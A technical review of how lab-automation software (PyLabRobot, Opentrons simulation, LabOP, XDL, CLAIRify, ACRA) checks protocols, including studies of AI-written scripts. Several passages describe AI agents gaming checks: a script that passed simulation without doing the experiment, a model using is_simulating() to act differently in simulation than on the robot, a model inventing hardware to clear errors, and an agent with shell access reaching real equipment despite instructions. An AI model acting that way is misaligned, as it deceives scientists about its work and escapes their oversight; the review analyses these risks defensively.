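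If the master mix program runs on a real robot with no dead volume declared, the tracker stops it at well 23, after the robot has dispensed 990 µL. Running it first on the software-only backend reveals the same error before any master mix is used. Wierenga and colleagues also built a simulator that displays the deck in a web browser and works with any robot whose deck PyLabRobot can describe.

These simulations leave out nearly all the physics. K-Dense describes tracker state as "bookkeeping, not sensing." The software-only backend does not plan the robot arm's path, test whether the arm can reach a well, or detect collisions along the way. K-Dense's separate geometry check treats each object as a box and looks for overlaps, but it does not cover moving parts, lids, tubing or cables. Plate readers also have a software-only backend, which does not model the optics or the chemistry of the assay.

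Language models have been part of the plan for PyLabRobot from early on. Wierenga and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 some examples of PyLabRobot code and used it to turn plain English requests into programs for the robot. Under K-Dense's guide, which was written for much more capable agents, an agent may plan and simulate but must never connect to equipment by itself. A trained person must compare the physical deck with the software's description before a live run.

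That line is only an instruction, however, and an agent can fail to follow it. K-Dense's own planning tools cannot select a real robot, but the guide's settings also allow the agent to write files and run shell commands. An agent on a computer connected to a robot could therefore write a program that uses the real backend. Keeping the agent away from the hardware requires a barrier in the laboratory's network or in the robot itself.

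### Solving for the volumes

All of these checks start from volumes that somebody has already chosen. *Automatic Volume Management for Programmable Microfluidics* (Ahmed Amin, Mithuna Thottethodi and colleagues, 2008) describes a compiler that calculates the volumes itself. The scientist specifies the proportions of each mixture, and the compiler finds volumes that don't exhaust a fluid, overflow a container or fall below the smallest amount the hardware can measure.

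They showed that this is a linear program, which means finding the best values for some unknowns given limits on weighted sums of them. Standard methods for solving linear programs can be slow, so they also developed a faster method that adds constraints.

In the master mix example, let x be the volume of mix in each well and y the volume of template or water. The original recipe has 45 µL of mix and 5 µL of template or water, so keeping its proportions requires x = 9y. The tube holds 1,000 µL, of which 50 µL is dead volume, so 24x ≤ 950 and x ≤ 39.58. The largest reaction that fits therefore has about 39.6 µL of mix and 4.4 µL of template or water, or 44 µL in all.

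The robot can make it only if the pipette's minimum volume is low enough. A pipette with a 1 µL minimum can handle 4.4 µL. With a 5 µL minimum, y must be at least 5 and x at least 45, which is more than the tube can supply, so the problem has no solution and the laboratory needs more master mix.

Extreme proportions cause a different problem. If a robot can transfer no less than 1 µL, diluting a sample 1,000-fold in one step takes a container that holds 1,000 µL, so a 300 µL well is too small. But the robot can add 5 µL of sample to 45 µL of water, then dilute the product the same way twice more, and the three tenfold dilutions make 1,000-fold. Amin, Thottethodi and colleagues used this technique, which they called cascading, to find workable volumes for protocols that had none as written. Their compiler could also make a fluid more than once if it had too many uses.

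Software that solves for volumes has more control over the experiment than software that only checks them. A checker rejects the 50 µL reaction and leaves the decision to someone else, whereas a solver changes it to 44 µL. This is probably harmless for PCR. But if the amount of sample determines whether a rare molecule is detectable, the smaller volume could spoil the result, and the compiler can't account for that unless the scientist adds a lower limit.

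### Inventory and execution records

Volume calculations depend on their starting values, and typing these into each protocol by hand is a poor way to supply them. Aquarium, a laboratory system from the University of Washington, connects the protocol to the inventory. Each operation has inputs and outputs defined by sample type and container type, so a plate of bacteria cannot be used in a step that requires purified DNA in a tube. A user's plan links each input to an item in stock or to the output of an earlier operation.

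These types describe what a thing is, whereas BioScript's describe what it might react with. If somebody swaps two tubes of DNA, both still have the right type, and the plan passes.

Aquarium gives its instructions to technicians instead of robots. *Building an Open Representation for Biological Protocols* (Bartley, Beal and colleagues, 2023) describes the Laboratory Open Protocol language (LabOP), which is designed for both. LabOP takes its laboratory operations from Autoprotocol and its handling of groups of samples from Aquarium. A LabOP protocol can refer to "wells A1 to D2" as a unit, whereas an Autoprotocol file has to name every well. Software can export a LabOP protocol as written instructions for a person, as an Autoprotocol file, or as code for an Opentrons robot.

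Before a protocol is exported for a particular laboratory, the software can add up the demand for master mix, which is 1,080 µL. It can calculate the 1,130 µL needed with dead volume included only after somebody has chosen the tube and pipette. Because dead volume depends on that choice, a protocol that passed in one laboratory needs to be checked again for another.

LabOP also keeps execution records, which can include when a run took place, who carried it out, and on what equipment. Bartley and colleagues wanted these mainly to make results traceable, but they could also supply the starting volumes for the next run. If a run stopped after 12 wells, the tube should hold 540 µL more than expected from the protocol's final total.

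### Why the totals drift

Volume tracking adds to the destination exactly the volume it removes from the source. In UniteLabs' tutorial, eight channels move 100 µL each, after which the tracker records 800 µL less in the trough and 100 µL in each well. Real transfers are less exact, so the recorded and actual volumes gradually diverge.

Some liquid leaves the containers without any command. It evaporates from open wells while they sit idle, and Autoprotocol corrects only for deliberate evaporation steps. Liquid also clings to the inside of the tip. Singer Instruments, which makes laboratory robots, recommends water-repellent tips to reduce this loss with small volumes and with sticky liquids such as glycerol. It also explains that a tip that goes too deep can carry extra liquid away on its outside, while one that is too shallow may draw air. Liquid climbs into narrow tips by capillary action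 before the pipette starts to draw, so the source loses more than the software subtracts.

Pipettes also introduce errors. Hamilton's *measure liquid transfers* distinguishes trueness (how far the average volume is from the intended one) from precision (how much repeated transfers vary). In a running total, random errors partly cancel, but a constant bias accumulates.

pipettin-bot's *Pipette calibration assays*, from an open-source robot project, gives a figure to work with. The project found that surface tension causes trouble when a 200 µL pipette handles less than 20 µL, and that correction can bring the error down to 1%. Suppose the master mix transfers have a 1% error too, and the pipette always draws too much. Each transfer then takes 45.45 µL while the software subtracts 45 µL.

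A tube that starts with 1,130 µL satisfies the check exactly. After 23 wells the recorded volume is 95 µL, which is enough for one more transfer and the dead volume. The tube actually contains 1,130 − 23 × 45.45 = 84.65 µL. Only 34.65 µL of that is above the dead volume, so the last well, which is the no-template control in this preparation, gets about 10 µL less than it should.

If the 1% were random scatter instead, the typical error after 24 transfers would be 0.45 × √24, or about 2.2 µL, compared with 10.8 µL for the constant bias. In both cases, the remedy is to load more liquid than the calculation requires. An extra 11 µL would cover the bias in this example, but Hamilton advises treating published pipetting specifications as the best case, so a laboratory would be wise to add considerably more.

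A wrong starting volume can easily matter more than all of this. If somebody puts 900 µL in a tube that the file lists as 1,130 µL, the calculated volume is 230 µL too high before the first transfer, and subtracting each transfer correctly will not reveal the error.

Some liquid handlers measure the available volume during the run, which can correct the total. Illumina's *Liquid Level Detection* describes sensors that do this by detecting a change in electrical capacitance. Only four channels on the 96-channel pipetting head it describes have these sensors, so a shortage in one of the other 92 wells can go unnoticed. A camera can also detect some failed dispenses.

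The sensor measures the height of the liquid, and the software uses the container's shape to convert that height to a volume. Tecan's *troubleshooting for no liquid detected or not enough liquid detected* recommends checking the tube diameter in the software when the volumes disagree. In a straight-sided tube, the calculated volume is proportional to the square of the diameter. If the diameter in the file is 10% too large, the calculated volume is 1.1² = 1.21 times the true volume, so a tube that contains 500 µL appears to contain 605 µL. A laboratory that used this reading to correct its running total would replace an error of a few microliters with one of 105 µL.

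## Opentrons: running the protocol against virtual hardware

Opentrons' software checks a Python protocol by running it with virtual pipettes and virtual modules (add-on devices such as heaters and thermocyclers) in place of real hardware. The run produces either a complete list of the commands the robot would receive or an error. Several studies of AI-written liquid-handling scripts use this result as a measure of success, so it matters which faults the check can reveal.

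### From Python file to command list

According to Opentrons' *Python Protocol API*, every protocol is a Python script that can perform any computation its libraries support. A script can read its volumes from a spreadsheet, or fill 24 wells with one transfer instruction inside a loop, so a reader may have to execute the file to see which transfers the robot will make.

During the analysis, a program called the Protocol Engine receives each command and updates a record of the robot's state. When the PCR protocol picks up its first tip, the engine marks that position in the rack as empty and attaches a tip to the virtual pipette. A command to draw 45 µL is valid only if the pipette has a tip with room for that volume, and afterwards the record shows 45 µL in the tip. If a command is impossible in the current state, the engine raises an error and the analysis ends. No motor moves and a one-hour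 incubation takes no time, so even a long protocol is quick to check.

Opentrons offers this check in several forms. Its app analyzes every protocol a user imports. The command `opentrons_simulate`, described in Opentrons' *Execute and Simulate*, returns a readable log of the robot's steps or raises an exception. The companion command `opentrons_execute` runs the same file on the real robot. Opentrons' *protocol-verification*, a set of instructions for AI agents, also describes an analyze command, which lists the commands, labware, pipettes, modules and errors as structured data. Structured output suits a safety gate better than the readable log because a laboratory's own software can apply further rules to it.

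Protocol Designer, the graphical editor, checks a timeline of steps as the user builds it. In March 2026 Opentrons (2026) announced another tool, Protocol Visualization, for its Flex robot. It animates the protocol step by step, showing the deck, the tips used and the liquid in each well, and it needs only the app and a protocol file. Opentrons' *Protocol Visualization* describes the same feature for the older OT-2 robot. If the analysis found an error, the animation stops at that step.

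Visualization helps a scientist notice when a protocol does something unintended, but someone has to watch it. Opentrons' chief executive, James Atwood, says in *Opentrons introduces dynamic simulation, visualization for AI-generated lab workflows* (Demaitre, 2026) that users can step through workflows of 10,000 or more actions. Watching 10,000 actions at one per second would take almost three hours, so a self-driving laboratory that generates several such protocols a day would need someone to watch animations for much of the day.

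Executing a file to check it can produce false errors. If a protocol imports a Python package that is on the robot but not on the user's computer, the app's analysis fails even though the protocol is correct. When version 6.0.0 of the app introduced the analysis, users of BiomationScripter, a package for writing laboratory protocols, were warned about this error and told they could ignore it and run the protocol anyway.

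Analysis also carries a security risk because it runs the protocol's Python script before anybody has approved it, and the script can delete files or send data over a network. A laboratory that accepts protocols from an AI agent should therefore analyze them on an isolated computer with no connection to the robots.

### Errors, warnings and silence

The same fault can have different consequences in a Python file and in Protocol Designer. The table covers ordinary pipetting and movement commands.

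| Fault | Python file | Protocol Designer |
|---|---|---|
| No tips left | error | error |
| Plate moved onto a heater-shaker with its latch closed | error | error |
| More liquid drawn than the source well holds | accepted | warning |
| Destination well overflows | accepted | warning |
| Volume below the pipette's minimum | accepted | warning |

Only errors, not warnings, block the run. The faults that Opentrons' *Warnings and errors* classes as errors would prevent the robot from carrying out a command. Dispensing 50 µL into a full well would make it overflow, but the robot can still complete the motion, so Opentrons treats the overflow as a problem for the scientist to resolve.

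The third fault in the PCR preparation, moving a plate to a thermocycler whose lid is shut, is also an error. If the protocol has closed the lid and not reopened it, the engine's record shows a closed lid and the move fails during the analysis. Closing the lid by hand after the analysis does not change that record, so only a command check on the real device can detect it.

The software also reports an error when a protocol sets a module outside its range. Opentrons (2022) gives the heater-shaker a maximum of 95 °C and a shaking range of 200 to 3,000 revolutions per minute, so a protocol that sets the temperature to 120 °C fails before it reaches the heater. A setting of 90 °C passes, even if the sample is an enzyme that stops working at 60 °C.

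Several checks concern the deck. A protocol cannot load two plates into the same slot, and items in adjacent slots can also conflict. Opentrons' *Heater-Shaker Module* advises against placing anything taller than 53 mm to the left or right of the heater-shaker, because the latch could hit it. Opentrons' own tube racks are taller than that, so the master mix should not sit in one beside the heater-shaker. The software raises an error if a protocol places tall labware to the left or right of the heater-shaker or puts another module next to it, but Opentrons promises these errors only for the OT-2.

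Just before a run, the Flex also compares the protocol with the deck configuration, a record of which fixtures and modules are in which slots. If the protocol needs a heater-shaker in slot D3 and the record shows a waste chute there, Opentrons blocks the run until the user resolves the conflict by moving the equipment and then tapping "Update deck". Tapping alone clears the warning, so if the user taps without moving the waste chute, the record will be wrong and the software will no longer detect the conflict.

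Partial tip pickup is harder to check. The Flex's 96-channel pipette is about as large as a plate, and it can pick up a single column of eight tips. The other 88 nozzles then hang over a neighboring slot, where they may strike a tall tip rack as the pipette descends. The software calculates the area the whole pipette will cover, looks up the height of whatever is in the surrounding slots, and raises an error if the pipette would hit it. This works because the pipette moves along straight axes above a fixed grid of slots. RABIT, a checker for chemistry laboratories, has to handle robot arms, which move much more freely.

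Some simulation results depend on which version of the Python interface is specified near the top of the protocol file. Dispensing more than the tip contains raises an error in version 2.17 and later, but in earlier versions the robot just dispenses what the tip holds.

Version 2.16 changed how the software handles a volume of zero. Before that, a command to draw 0 µL filled the tip completely, and a command to dispense 0 µL emptied it. If a protocol used a 300 µL pipette to dilute 24 DNA samples to the same concentration with water, a sample that needed no water would get 300 µL. Every command is valid, so the simulation finishes without an error. A language model trained on old scripts may well write an old version number in a new protocol, and the software will then apply the old rules.

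### What the software does with volumes

The Python interface can track liquid volumes. A protocol can declare the starting volume of each well or have the robot measure the liquid's height. The software updates these figures as the protocol moves liquid, and can use them to place the tip relative to the liquid's surface. Protocol Visualization also uses them for its colors and liquid levels. Unlike in PyLabRobot, an ordinary command to draw liquid does not fail when the declared volume has run out.

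Simulation therefore does not detect the shortage of master mix in a Python file, and it reports 24 successful transfers. Declaring liquids is optional, so a script may not even state the volume of master mix available. Protocol Designer requires a little more of the user, but it shows a warning after the user saves the step that takes too much.

A laboratory can detect the shortage without changing Opentrons' software. The structured analysis lists every draw and dispense with its volume and well, so a short program can read the list and, like PyLabRobot, keep a running total for each container.

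During a run, the Flex can also use a sensor to check whether a well contains liquid before the pipette draws from it. This feature, called liquid presence detection, was introduced in version 2.20 of the interface. The OT-2 has no such sensor, and Setty and colleagues add that it doesn't monitor whether it has drawn or dispensed anything. If a tube is empty, the OT-2 will keep drawing air and record each transfer as complete.

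### Drawing 5 µL with a 20 µL minimum

The PCR preparation's second fault is a 5 µL transfer with a pipette whose range is 20 to 300 µL, the same as a common OT-2 pipette. The Python interface accepts the transfer. Opentrons' published source code raises an error if a requested volume exceeds the room left in the tip, but the ordinary draw command doesn't check whether the volume is too small. Protocol Designer displays a warning that the transfer is below the pipette's minimum, but lets the protocol run.

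Treating the two limits differently makes mechanical sense. A pipette cannot draw 400 µL into a 300 µL tip without pulling liquid into its own mechanism. It can move its plunger far enough for 5 µL, but nobody has shown that it will deliver that volume. Opentrons weighs the liquid from its pipettes ten times at each pipette's minimum and maximum volumes (Opentrons, 2020). For this pipette, those are 20 µL and 300 µL, so the test covers nothing below 20 µL. An error of 1 µL is 5% of a 20 µL transfer but 20% of a 5 µL transfer.

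In the PCR preparation, each sample might then get 4 µL or 6 µL of template, though the log would show 5 µL in every case. The reaction would probably still work, since PCR copies the DNA many times, but a protocol for estimating how much DNA a sample contained would give wrong results.

The Flex's 50 µL pipettes have a similar gap. A protocol has to switch them to low-volume mode before drawing 3 µL. Opentrons raises an error if the pipette already contains liquid when it switches, but if the script leaves the switch out, the pipette still draws 3 µL in a mode whose minimum is 5 µL.

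This fault is easy to catch because each virtual pipette has a `min_volume` property that changes with its mode. One line of code before each draw can compare the requested volume with `min_volume` and stop the script if the volume is too small. A language model could add this line itself, but a laboratory would do better to run the check on the analyzed command list, so that it happens even if the line is missing from the script.

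### One execution out of many

A successful simulation covers one execution of the Python file. The robot executes the file again on real hardware rather than replaying the list of commands the simulation produced, so the second execution can differ from the first.

Runtime parameters are one source of difference. According to Opentrons' *Protocol Setup*, a protocol can let the user change volumes, labware and pipette type just before a run. For example, the number of PCR wells might be a parameter with a default of 24. The default uses 25 tips from a rack of 96 and passes analysis, but a user who chooses 96 wells needs 97 tips. Analyzing the file once with each number from 1 to 96 would find this fault and take only computing time.

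Sensor readings are harder to cover because they have far more possible values. The zeros that stand in for absorbance readings can leave a branch unchecked. They can also end up in the log, because Opentrons computes the text of a protocol's comments during the analysis. A comment meant to report a measured absorbance therefore can't show the real value, and an AI system that learned from such comments would learn from placeholders.

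The interface also has a function, `is_simulating()`, that a script can call to check whether it is running on virtual hardware. Scientists use it to supply realistic dummy readings, but a script can also use it to issue different commands in simulation and on the robot. A language model that has to repair a script until the simulator stops reporting errors could do this without bad intentions, because skipping the failing instruction during simulation is a quick way to clear the errors. The fault then appears on the real robot.

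Rejecting every script that uses the function would block many legitimate plate-reader protocols. A better rule would be to compare the commands during the run with the analyzed list and pause at the first difference. This check would also catch scripts that depend on random numbers, the time of day or a file that has changed since the analysis. For a protocol meant to branch on a measurement, the laboratory would need an approved list for each branch.

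Both executions can produce the same commands and still share a mistake. Atwood told Demaitre that the simulation mirrors the Flex's execution environment. This is usually an advantage, because the two are unlikely to interpret a command differently, but it also means that a fault in the shared code affects both. Opentrons' release notes describe one such fault, now fixed, in which the software miscalculated the maximum volume for some transfers with the 50 µL pipettes. A simulator that uses the same calculation cannot detect the error.

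### Plates and positions on the real deck

The software builds the virtual deck from labware definitions, so an error in a definition carries over into the simulation. tobiasko, a Flex user, reported on GitHub that the robot's gripper dropped a custom deep-well plate onto a magnetic block instead of placing it there, then closed above the plate when trying to lift it off again. A plate with a definition supplied by Opentrons worked in the same protocol, so tobiasko suspected that the custom definition lacked some of the gripper's height information. No earlier check had stopped the run, since the robot attempted both moves.

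The robot also needs labware offsets, which are small corrections to the calculated positions. A person measures them by moving the pipette in steps of 0.1, 1 or 10 mm until it lines up with the plate. The Flex will not start a run if any labware lacks an offset, but it checks only that the offset exists. The person judges by eye whether the alignment is right. The wells of the 96-well plate described earlier are 6.86 mm across, so a 4 mm error in the offset puts the center of the tip outside the well.

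Since version 8.4 of the robot's software, one measured offset can serve as the default for every plate of the same type, in any slot and any protocol. This saves much repeated work, but one bad measurement can now affect many experiments. A Python file can also set an offset, which users cannot change from the touchscreen. An offset written by a language model is not based on a measurement of the deck, so a laboratory should reject offsets in AI-written files unless somebody has checked them on the robot.

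### AI-written scripts in the simulator

Researchers began using the simulator in 2023 to give language models quick feedback. In *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation*, Inagaki, Kato and colleagues (2023) asked two OpenAI models to write OT-2 scripts for replacing the liquid in which cells grow. Their software ran each script through `opentrons_simulate`, sent any error message back to the model, and allowed up to five attempts.

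With step-by-step instructions, GPT-4 passed on the first attempt in 13 of 22 sessions (59%) and within five attempts in 21 (95%). When the prompt gave only the goal, it passed on the first attempt in 3 of 17 sessions and eventually in 12. GPT-3.5 never passed on the first attempt, and four of its ten step-by-step sessions began with an error about an outdated interface version number.

Inagaki and colleagues also tried a longer protocol, which tests whether cells are alive. The script passed the simulation, but when they read it, they found that it avoided the errors without doing the experiment as instructed. The simulator cannot detect this because it has no description of the intended experiment. An empty protocol would also pass, because it contains no impossible commands. For the same reason, the simulator accepts a protocol that takes a tip that has touched template and reuses it in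 the no-template control, which is one of the assay errors that AEGIS looks for.

More recent systems pass simulation more often and on harder tasks. *Autonomous Liquid-handling Robotics Scripting for Accessible and Responsible Protein Engineering* presents LabscriptAI, in which several AI agents write and validate scripts. It produced scripts that passed simulation for 49 of 55 tasks (89.1%) across four levels of difficulty, outperforming Opentrons' own AI tool as well as GPT-5 and other models working alone. In the laboratory, it also automated the production and testing of 298 fluorescent protein variants designed by 53 student teams.

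In a public comment on the preprint, a reader asked how many of the 49 scripts would run on a robot, because the reader had seen scripts pass simulation and then fail immediately after upload. This can happen when the robot's software is too old to support the script's interface version, or when the robot lacks a custom labware file that was on the author's computer. Simulating the script with the robot's own software version and files would reveal both problems before upload.

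In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write an OT-2 script for Gibson assembly, a method of joining pieces of DNA, and gave them the simulator, web search and programming tools. An automatic grader checked the reagents, volumes and incubation as well as the code, with partial credit for each criterion. These checks would expose a script that passes the simulator by leaving out steps.

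The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.51 to 1.00, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly in all ten runs. Nine human experts, who had up to five hours each and could not use AI, averaged 0.20. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a coding-based test may have understated what biologists can do. Even so, current models can write correct scripts for a standard, well-documented procedure.

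Liu and colleagues then tried three DNA assemblies on a real Flex, using scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A person told the model which wells held the reagents and DNA, showed it webcam pictures of the deck, and loaded its scripts without editing them. Whenever a script failed to load, the person sent the model the exact error message. The usual mistakes were incorrect labware names and gripper commands, and the model consistently fixed them in one attempt. Once the scripts loaded without errors, all three assemblies ran to the end, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA had joined correctly.

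That is the best evidence here that fixing the errors the software reports can lead to a working experiment, though it comes from three runs of one procedure. The procedure also tolerates small errors fairly well. The researchers put the assembled DNA into bacteria and sequenced the colonies that grew, so a transfer that was 10% too small might have produced fewer colonies without changing the sequence. A measurement of drug potency would be much more sensitive to the same mistake. The person had also supplied the correct contents of each well, which the simulator could not have checked.

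The model did better on the real robot than in the simulated version of the task. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model had access to the simulator but did not always test its work thoroughly there, whereas the person loading scripts onto the robot kept going until every error was gone. A laboratory that relies on simulation should therefore simulate every script automatically rather than leave this to the model that wrote it.

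## XDL and CLAIRify: checking a chemical synthesis against the available hardware

An Opentrons script refers to particular pipettes and deck slots, so it works only on a robot that has them. XDL, the Chemical Description Language, instead lists the steps of a synthesis, such as adding, heating and filtering, in one file and describes the laboratory in another. Software that combines the two files can check whether the laboratory has what the synthesis needs.

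Mehr, Craven and colleagues (2020) introduced XDL, with 44 kinds of step, in *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution*. They ran it mainly on the Chemputer, a modular robot from the University of Glasgow that moves liquids between vessels through a shared backbone of pumps and valves.

### From steps to valves

Suppose a chemist has put a mixture of sand and table salt into a filter flask and wants to wash out the salt with warm water. Slightly simplified, the XDL is:

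```
<Add vessel="reactor" reagent="water" volume="50 mL"/>
<HeatChill vessel="reactor" temp="40 °C" time="10 min"/>
<Filter vessel="reactor"/>
```

The word `reactor` is a placeholder, and the procedure doesn't mention a pump or a valve. Pumps and valves appear in the hardware graph, a network in which each point is a piece of equipment and each line is a connection, such as a tube. A graph for this procedure could have a flask of water, a pump, a waste bottle and a 100 mL filter flask, all joined to one valve, with a heater attached to the filter flask.

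To compile the procedure, the software first identifies the procedure's requirements, in this case a supply of water and a vessel that can filter and reach 40 °C. It then searches the graph for matching equipment. For a synthesis of lidocaine, a local anesthetic, it selected a filter with a heating jacket as the reactor.

Next, the software breaks each step into smaller ones until the hardware can carry out every operation directly. If the pump holds 25 mL, adding 50 mL of water means connecting the pump to the water flask, drawing 25 mL, switching the valve to the filter flask, pushing the water out, and repeating these steps. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review, compares the resulting instructions to machine code.

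The software also adds operations that the chemist left out. Because liquids share the Chemputer's backbone, it inserts cleaning steps to stop one from contaminating the next, and it chooses the cleaning solvent using chemical compatibility rules.

Some of these details affect the result. In the lidocaine synthesis, the Chemputer filtered the mixture and discarded the liquid. Doing the same with the sand and salt would leave clean sand but lose the salt, and the procedure would compile even if the chemist wanted the salt.

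### What the compiler checks

Mehr and colleagues report that the software flags missing equipment, equipment that falls short of the required specification, and actions that the platform doesn't support. Applied to the sand and salt, their description gives these results:

| Problem | Does compilation reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The graph has no heater | yes, as a missing module |
| The heater reaches only 35 °C | yes, as a module below specification |
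| No tube leads from the valve to the filter flask | probably, since the requirements include connections |
| The procedure adds 200 mL to the 100 mL flask | not established |

The last row is uncertain because Mehr and colleagues mention modules, connections, reagents and temperatures as requirements, but not vessel sizes. A laboratory can test this by compiling a procedure that would overfill a small flask. If the compiler accepts it, a running volume total like PyLabRobot's would provide the missing check.

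Mehr and colleagues analyzed the hardware needs of 523 published syntheses and found that seven kinds of module would be enough for about 90% of them. In a well-equipped laboratory, most procedures would therefore pass the check for required modules whether or not their chemistry was sound.

When a procedure and the hardware graph don't match, the user can change either one. A chemist who has just bought a heater can add it to the graph, but a language model correcting an error could add a heater that doesn't exist. The software can also build a graph from a default template, so a procedure may compile successfully for a setup that no real laboratory has. Mehr and colleagues leave the chemist to check that the bottles and tubes match the graph.

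Keeping such files out of an AI agent's reach takes some care. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory where an agent can request measurements only within limits that a researcher has approved. The software rejected a request that the agent made before the researcher had switched on its access. But when the researcher later wanted to raise the limit from 20 injections to 30, the interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so somebody made the legitimate change directly in the record, bypassing the approval process.

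The Cronin Group, the Glasgow laboratory behind XDL, documents compilation and execution as separate commands, so a user can compile a procedure without starting the robot. According to *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* (Gahler, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), chemists also use a simulation mode, which runs the XDL procedure purely in Python, for final checks before the real run.

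Gahler and colleagues also added conditions to XDL. A new step takes a measurement, such as whether a mixture is red, and later steps can depend on the result. To show how general this is, they programmed a Chemputer to add 5 and 3 in binary by moving colored liquids between vials. Checking XDL procedures with conditions has the same limits as checking Python protocols. No check can settle every case in advance, and each simulated run tests only one branch.

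### A language model and a verifier

Writing XDL by hand is slow, so Mehr and colleagues built SynthReader, which uses 16,582 text patterns to translate published syntheses into XDL. They warned users not to trust its output blindly and provided an editor for correcting it. *Errors are Useful Prompts* (Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2023) introduced CLAIRify, which uses a language model instead of text patterns, along with a verifier, a program that checks each draft against fixed rules.

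The model was a version of GPT-3, which newer models have long since superseded. It had learned almost nothing about XDL in training. When Skreta and colleagues asked it to convert a procedure to XDL without further help, it mostly rephrased the English. They therefore put a description of the language in every prompt and ran this loop:

```
draft  = model(XDL description, instruction)
errors = verifier(draft)
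while errors remain, for up to ten rounds:
    draft  = model(XDL description, instruction, draft, errors)
    errors = verifier(draft)
```

The verifier applies five rules:

1. The draft must be valid XML, the general file format that XDL uses.
2. Every action must exist in XDL.
3. Every action must have its mandatory properties.
4. Any optional properties must be ones that the action allows.
5. The draft must define every vessel and reagent it uses, and if the laboratory has supplied a list of what is available, they must be on it.

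Only the fifth rule concerns the laboratory, and it just compares names. It doesn't test whether a tube connects two vessels or whether a heater can get hot enough, so it is a much weaker check than compiling against a hardware graph. If no list of available items is supplied, CLAIRify treats everything as available to the robot.

The way the software reported errors strongly affected the model's success. On ten procedures set aside for development, the model never produced valid XDL when the prompt included its previous draft and a notice that the draft was wrong, but no list of errors. Given a list of errors without the draft, it succeeded in 30% of cases when the list covered only the latest round and 50% when it covered all rounds. It succeeded every time when given both the draft and its latest errors. BioScript's warning of a potential hazard, which doesn't identify the hazard's location,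 resembles the notice that never led to valid XDL.

Skreta and colleagues tested CLAIRify on two collections. The first had 108 procedures, each under 1,000 characters long, from *Organic Syntheses*, a series of detailed laboratory methods. CLAIRify produced valid XDL for 105 of them and SynthReader for 92. The second collection had 40 simple experiments with edible household chemicals. CLAIRify produced valid XDL for all 40 and SynthReader for none, probably because SynthReader's patterns were designed for the style of published syntheses.

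This test counted any valid, non-empty plan as a success, so it measured little about the plans' quality. Expert chemists therefore compared the two programs' plans for the 108 syntheses without knowing which program had written each plan. They preferred CLAIRify's plan 75 times and SynthReader's 13 times, and rated the other 20 pairs about equal. CLAIRify left out fewer actions than SynthReader but included more incorrect ones.

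The verifier's error counts show how much the fifth rule depends on the laboratory's list. Skreta and colleagues supplied no list of equipment for the syntheses, and only 15 of the 642 errors caught were undefined vessels or reagents. Nearly all the rest were grammatical, such as a missing property. For the household experiments they supplied a list, which included a single mixing container called "beaker", and 47 of the 116 errors were undefined items.

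CLAIRify's verifier checked that properties such as temperature and time were present but not that their values were usable, so it accepted plans that gave a temperature as "boiling point" and a time as "until it becomes white". It also accepted plans that left out units, an omission Autoprotocol would have rejected, and plans that used a vessel twice without washing it. CLAIRify also could not predict collisions, which *PRISM* checks for in a digital twin.

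A real robot arm carried out three of the household plans. In two, it added vinegar or baking soda to red cabbage juice, which turns pink with an acid and blue with a base. In the third, it made lemonade. These runs show that a verified plan can work on a robot, but the arm relied on separate planning software to locate objects with a camera and work out the movements.

### Checking the translation as well as the syntax

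Recent work has concentrated on the faults that CLAIRify's verifier missed. Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin (2026), in *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation*, describe ACRA, a system that finds syntheses in published papers and translates them into XDL. It uses GPT-4o, which is itself well behind current models. Each draft goes through three checks:

1. A parser looks for syntax errors, badly defined units, and missing hardware or reagents.
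2. GPT-4o, working from a separate prompt, compares the draft with the original text and looks for missing or misplaced steps.
3. A simulation constrained by the chosen robot looks for settings outside its range, such as a stirring speed that is too high.

Pagel and colleagues tested ACRA on 150 procedures from the *Organic Syntheses* collection that CLAIRify had used. They allowed at most six rounds of correction. Their percentages imply that 149 procedures passed the first check, for syntax, and 142 passed all three, so seven with correct syntax failed a later check. Those failures are more useful to know about than the syntax pass rate, because CLAIRify had already produced valid XDL for 97% of the collection in 2023.

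A language model judged whether each translation matched its source, so some of the 142 counted as successful may be incorrect. The judging model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the draft, and each further attempt gives a faulty draft another chance to be accepted. A comparison with expert judgments would be stronger evidence, but the manual benchmark covered only eight procedures.

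Pagel and colleagues ran ACRA without its databases of boiling points, earlier translations and resolved ambiguities. It produced a procedure that passed validation but set too high a temperature for refluxing a methanol solution, which means boiling it while condensing the vapor back into the flask. Methanol boils at about 65 °C, but the simulation would accept a setting of 100 °C on a heater with a range up to 150 °C because the heater can reach that temperature. In a test of 75 procedures, adding the databases raised the share that passed every check from 85.3% to 93.3%.

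Translation also involves judgments that no hardware check can assess. ACRA turned "dropwise" into a ten-minute transfer. A German procedure called for lifting a flask halfway out of an oil bath, which the Chemputer cannot do, so ACRA lowered the temperature from 65 °C to 50 °C. Pagel and colleagues consider such approximations chemically reasonable in most cases, though their experimental evidence comes from six syntheses.

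### Yield, heat and reactions

A clean compilation means that the equipment in the graph can carry out the steps as written, but it does not show how much product they will make. One of the six syntheses came from a paper on sugar compounds, which said to extract the mixture 30 times with 20 mL of solvent. ACRA treated this as a misprint and changed 30 to 3, reducing the solvent from 600 mL to 60 mL. The synthesis passed every check before the run and the robot completed it, but the starting material did not react. A chemist then followed the published version closely, with several variations in equipment, and that failed too, so ACRA's correction was probably not the cause.

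The check also leaves out heat. Skreta and colleagues illustrate CLAIRify's strengths with a procedure that cools a solution of an oxidizing agent to 0 °C and then adds a second solution drop by drop. Chemists often work this way to keep a reaction from heating up. CLAIRify's plan is more complete than SynthReader's, which consists of adding a volume of zero. But it cools the wrong vessel, which is still empty, and later transfers the second solution into the uncooled oxidizer with no instruction to go slowly. The extra heat might do no harm with such small quantities, but the same mistake could be dangerous on a larger scale, and the XDL would still be valid.

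XDL limits what software can check. Pagel and colleagues suggest adding control over the rate of heating or cooling. Until a procedure can state that rate, a compiler cannot compare it with a safe maximum. Other hazards depend on facts outside both files. Mehr and colleagues used XDL to make Dess-Martin periodinane, a common reagent whose preparation carries a risk of explosion from impurities. The graph records which bottle supplies a chemical, but not how pure the contents are.

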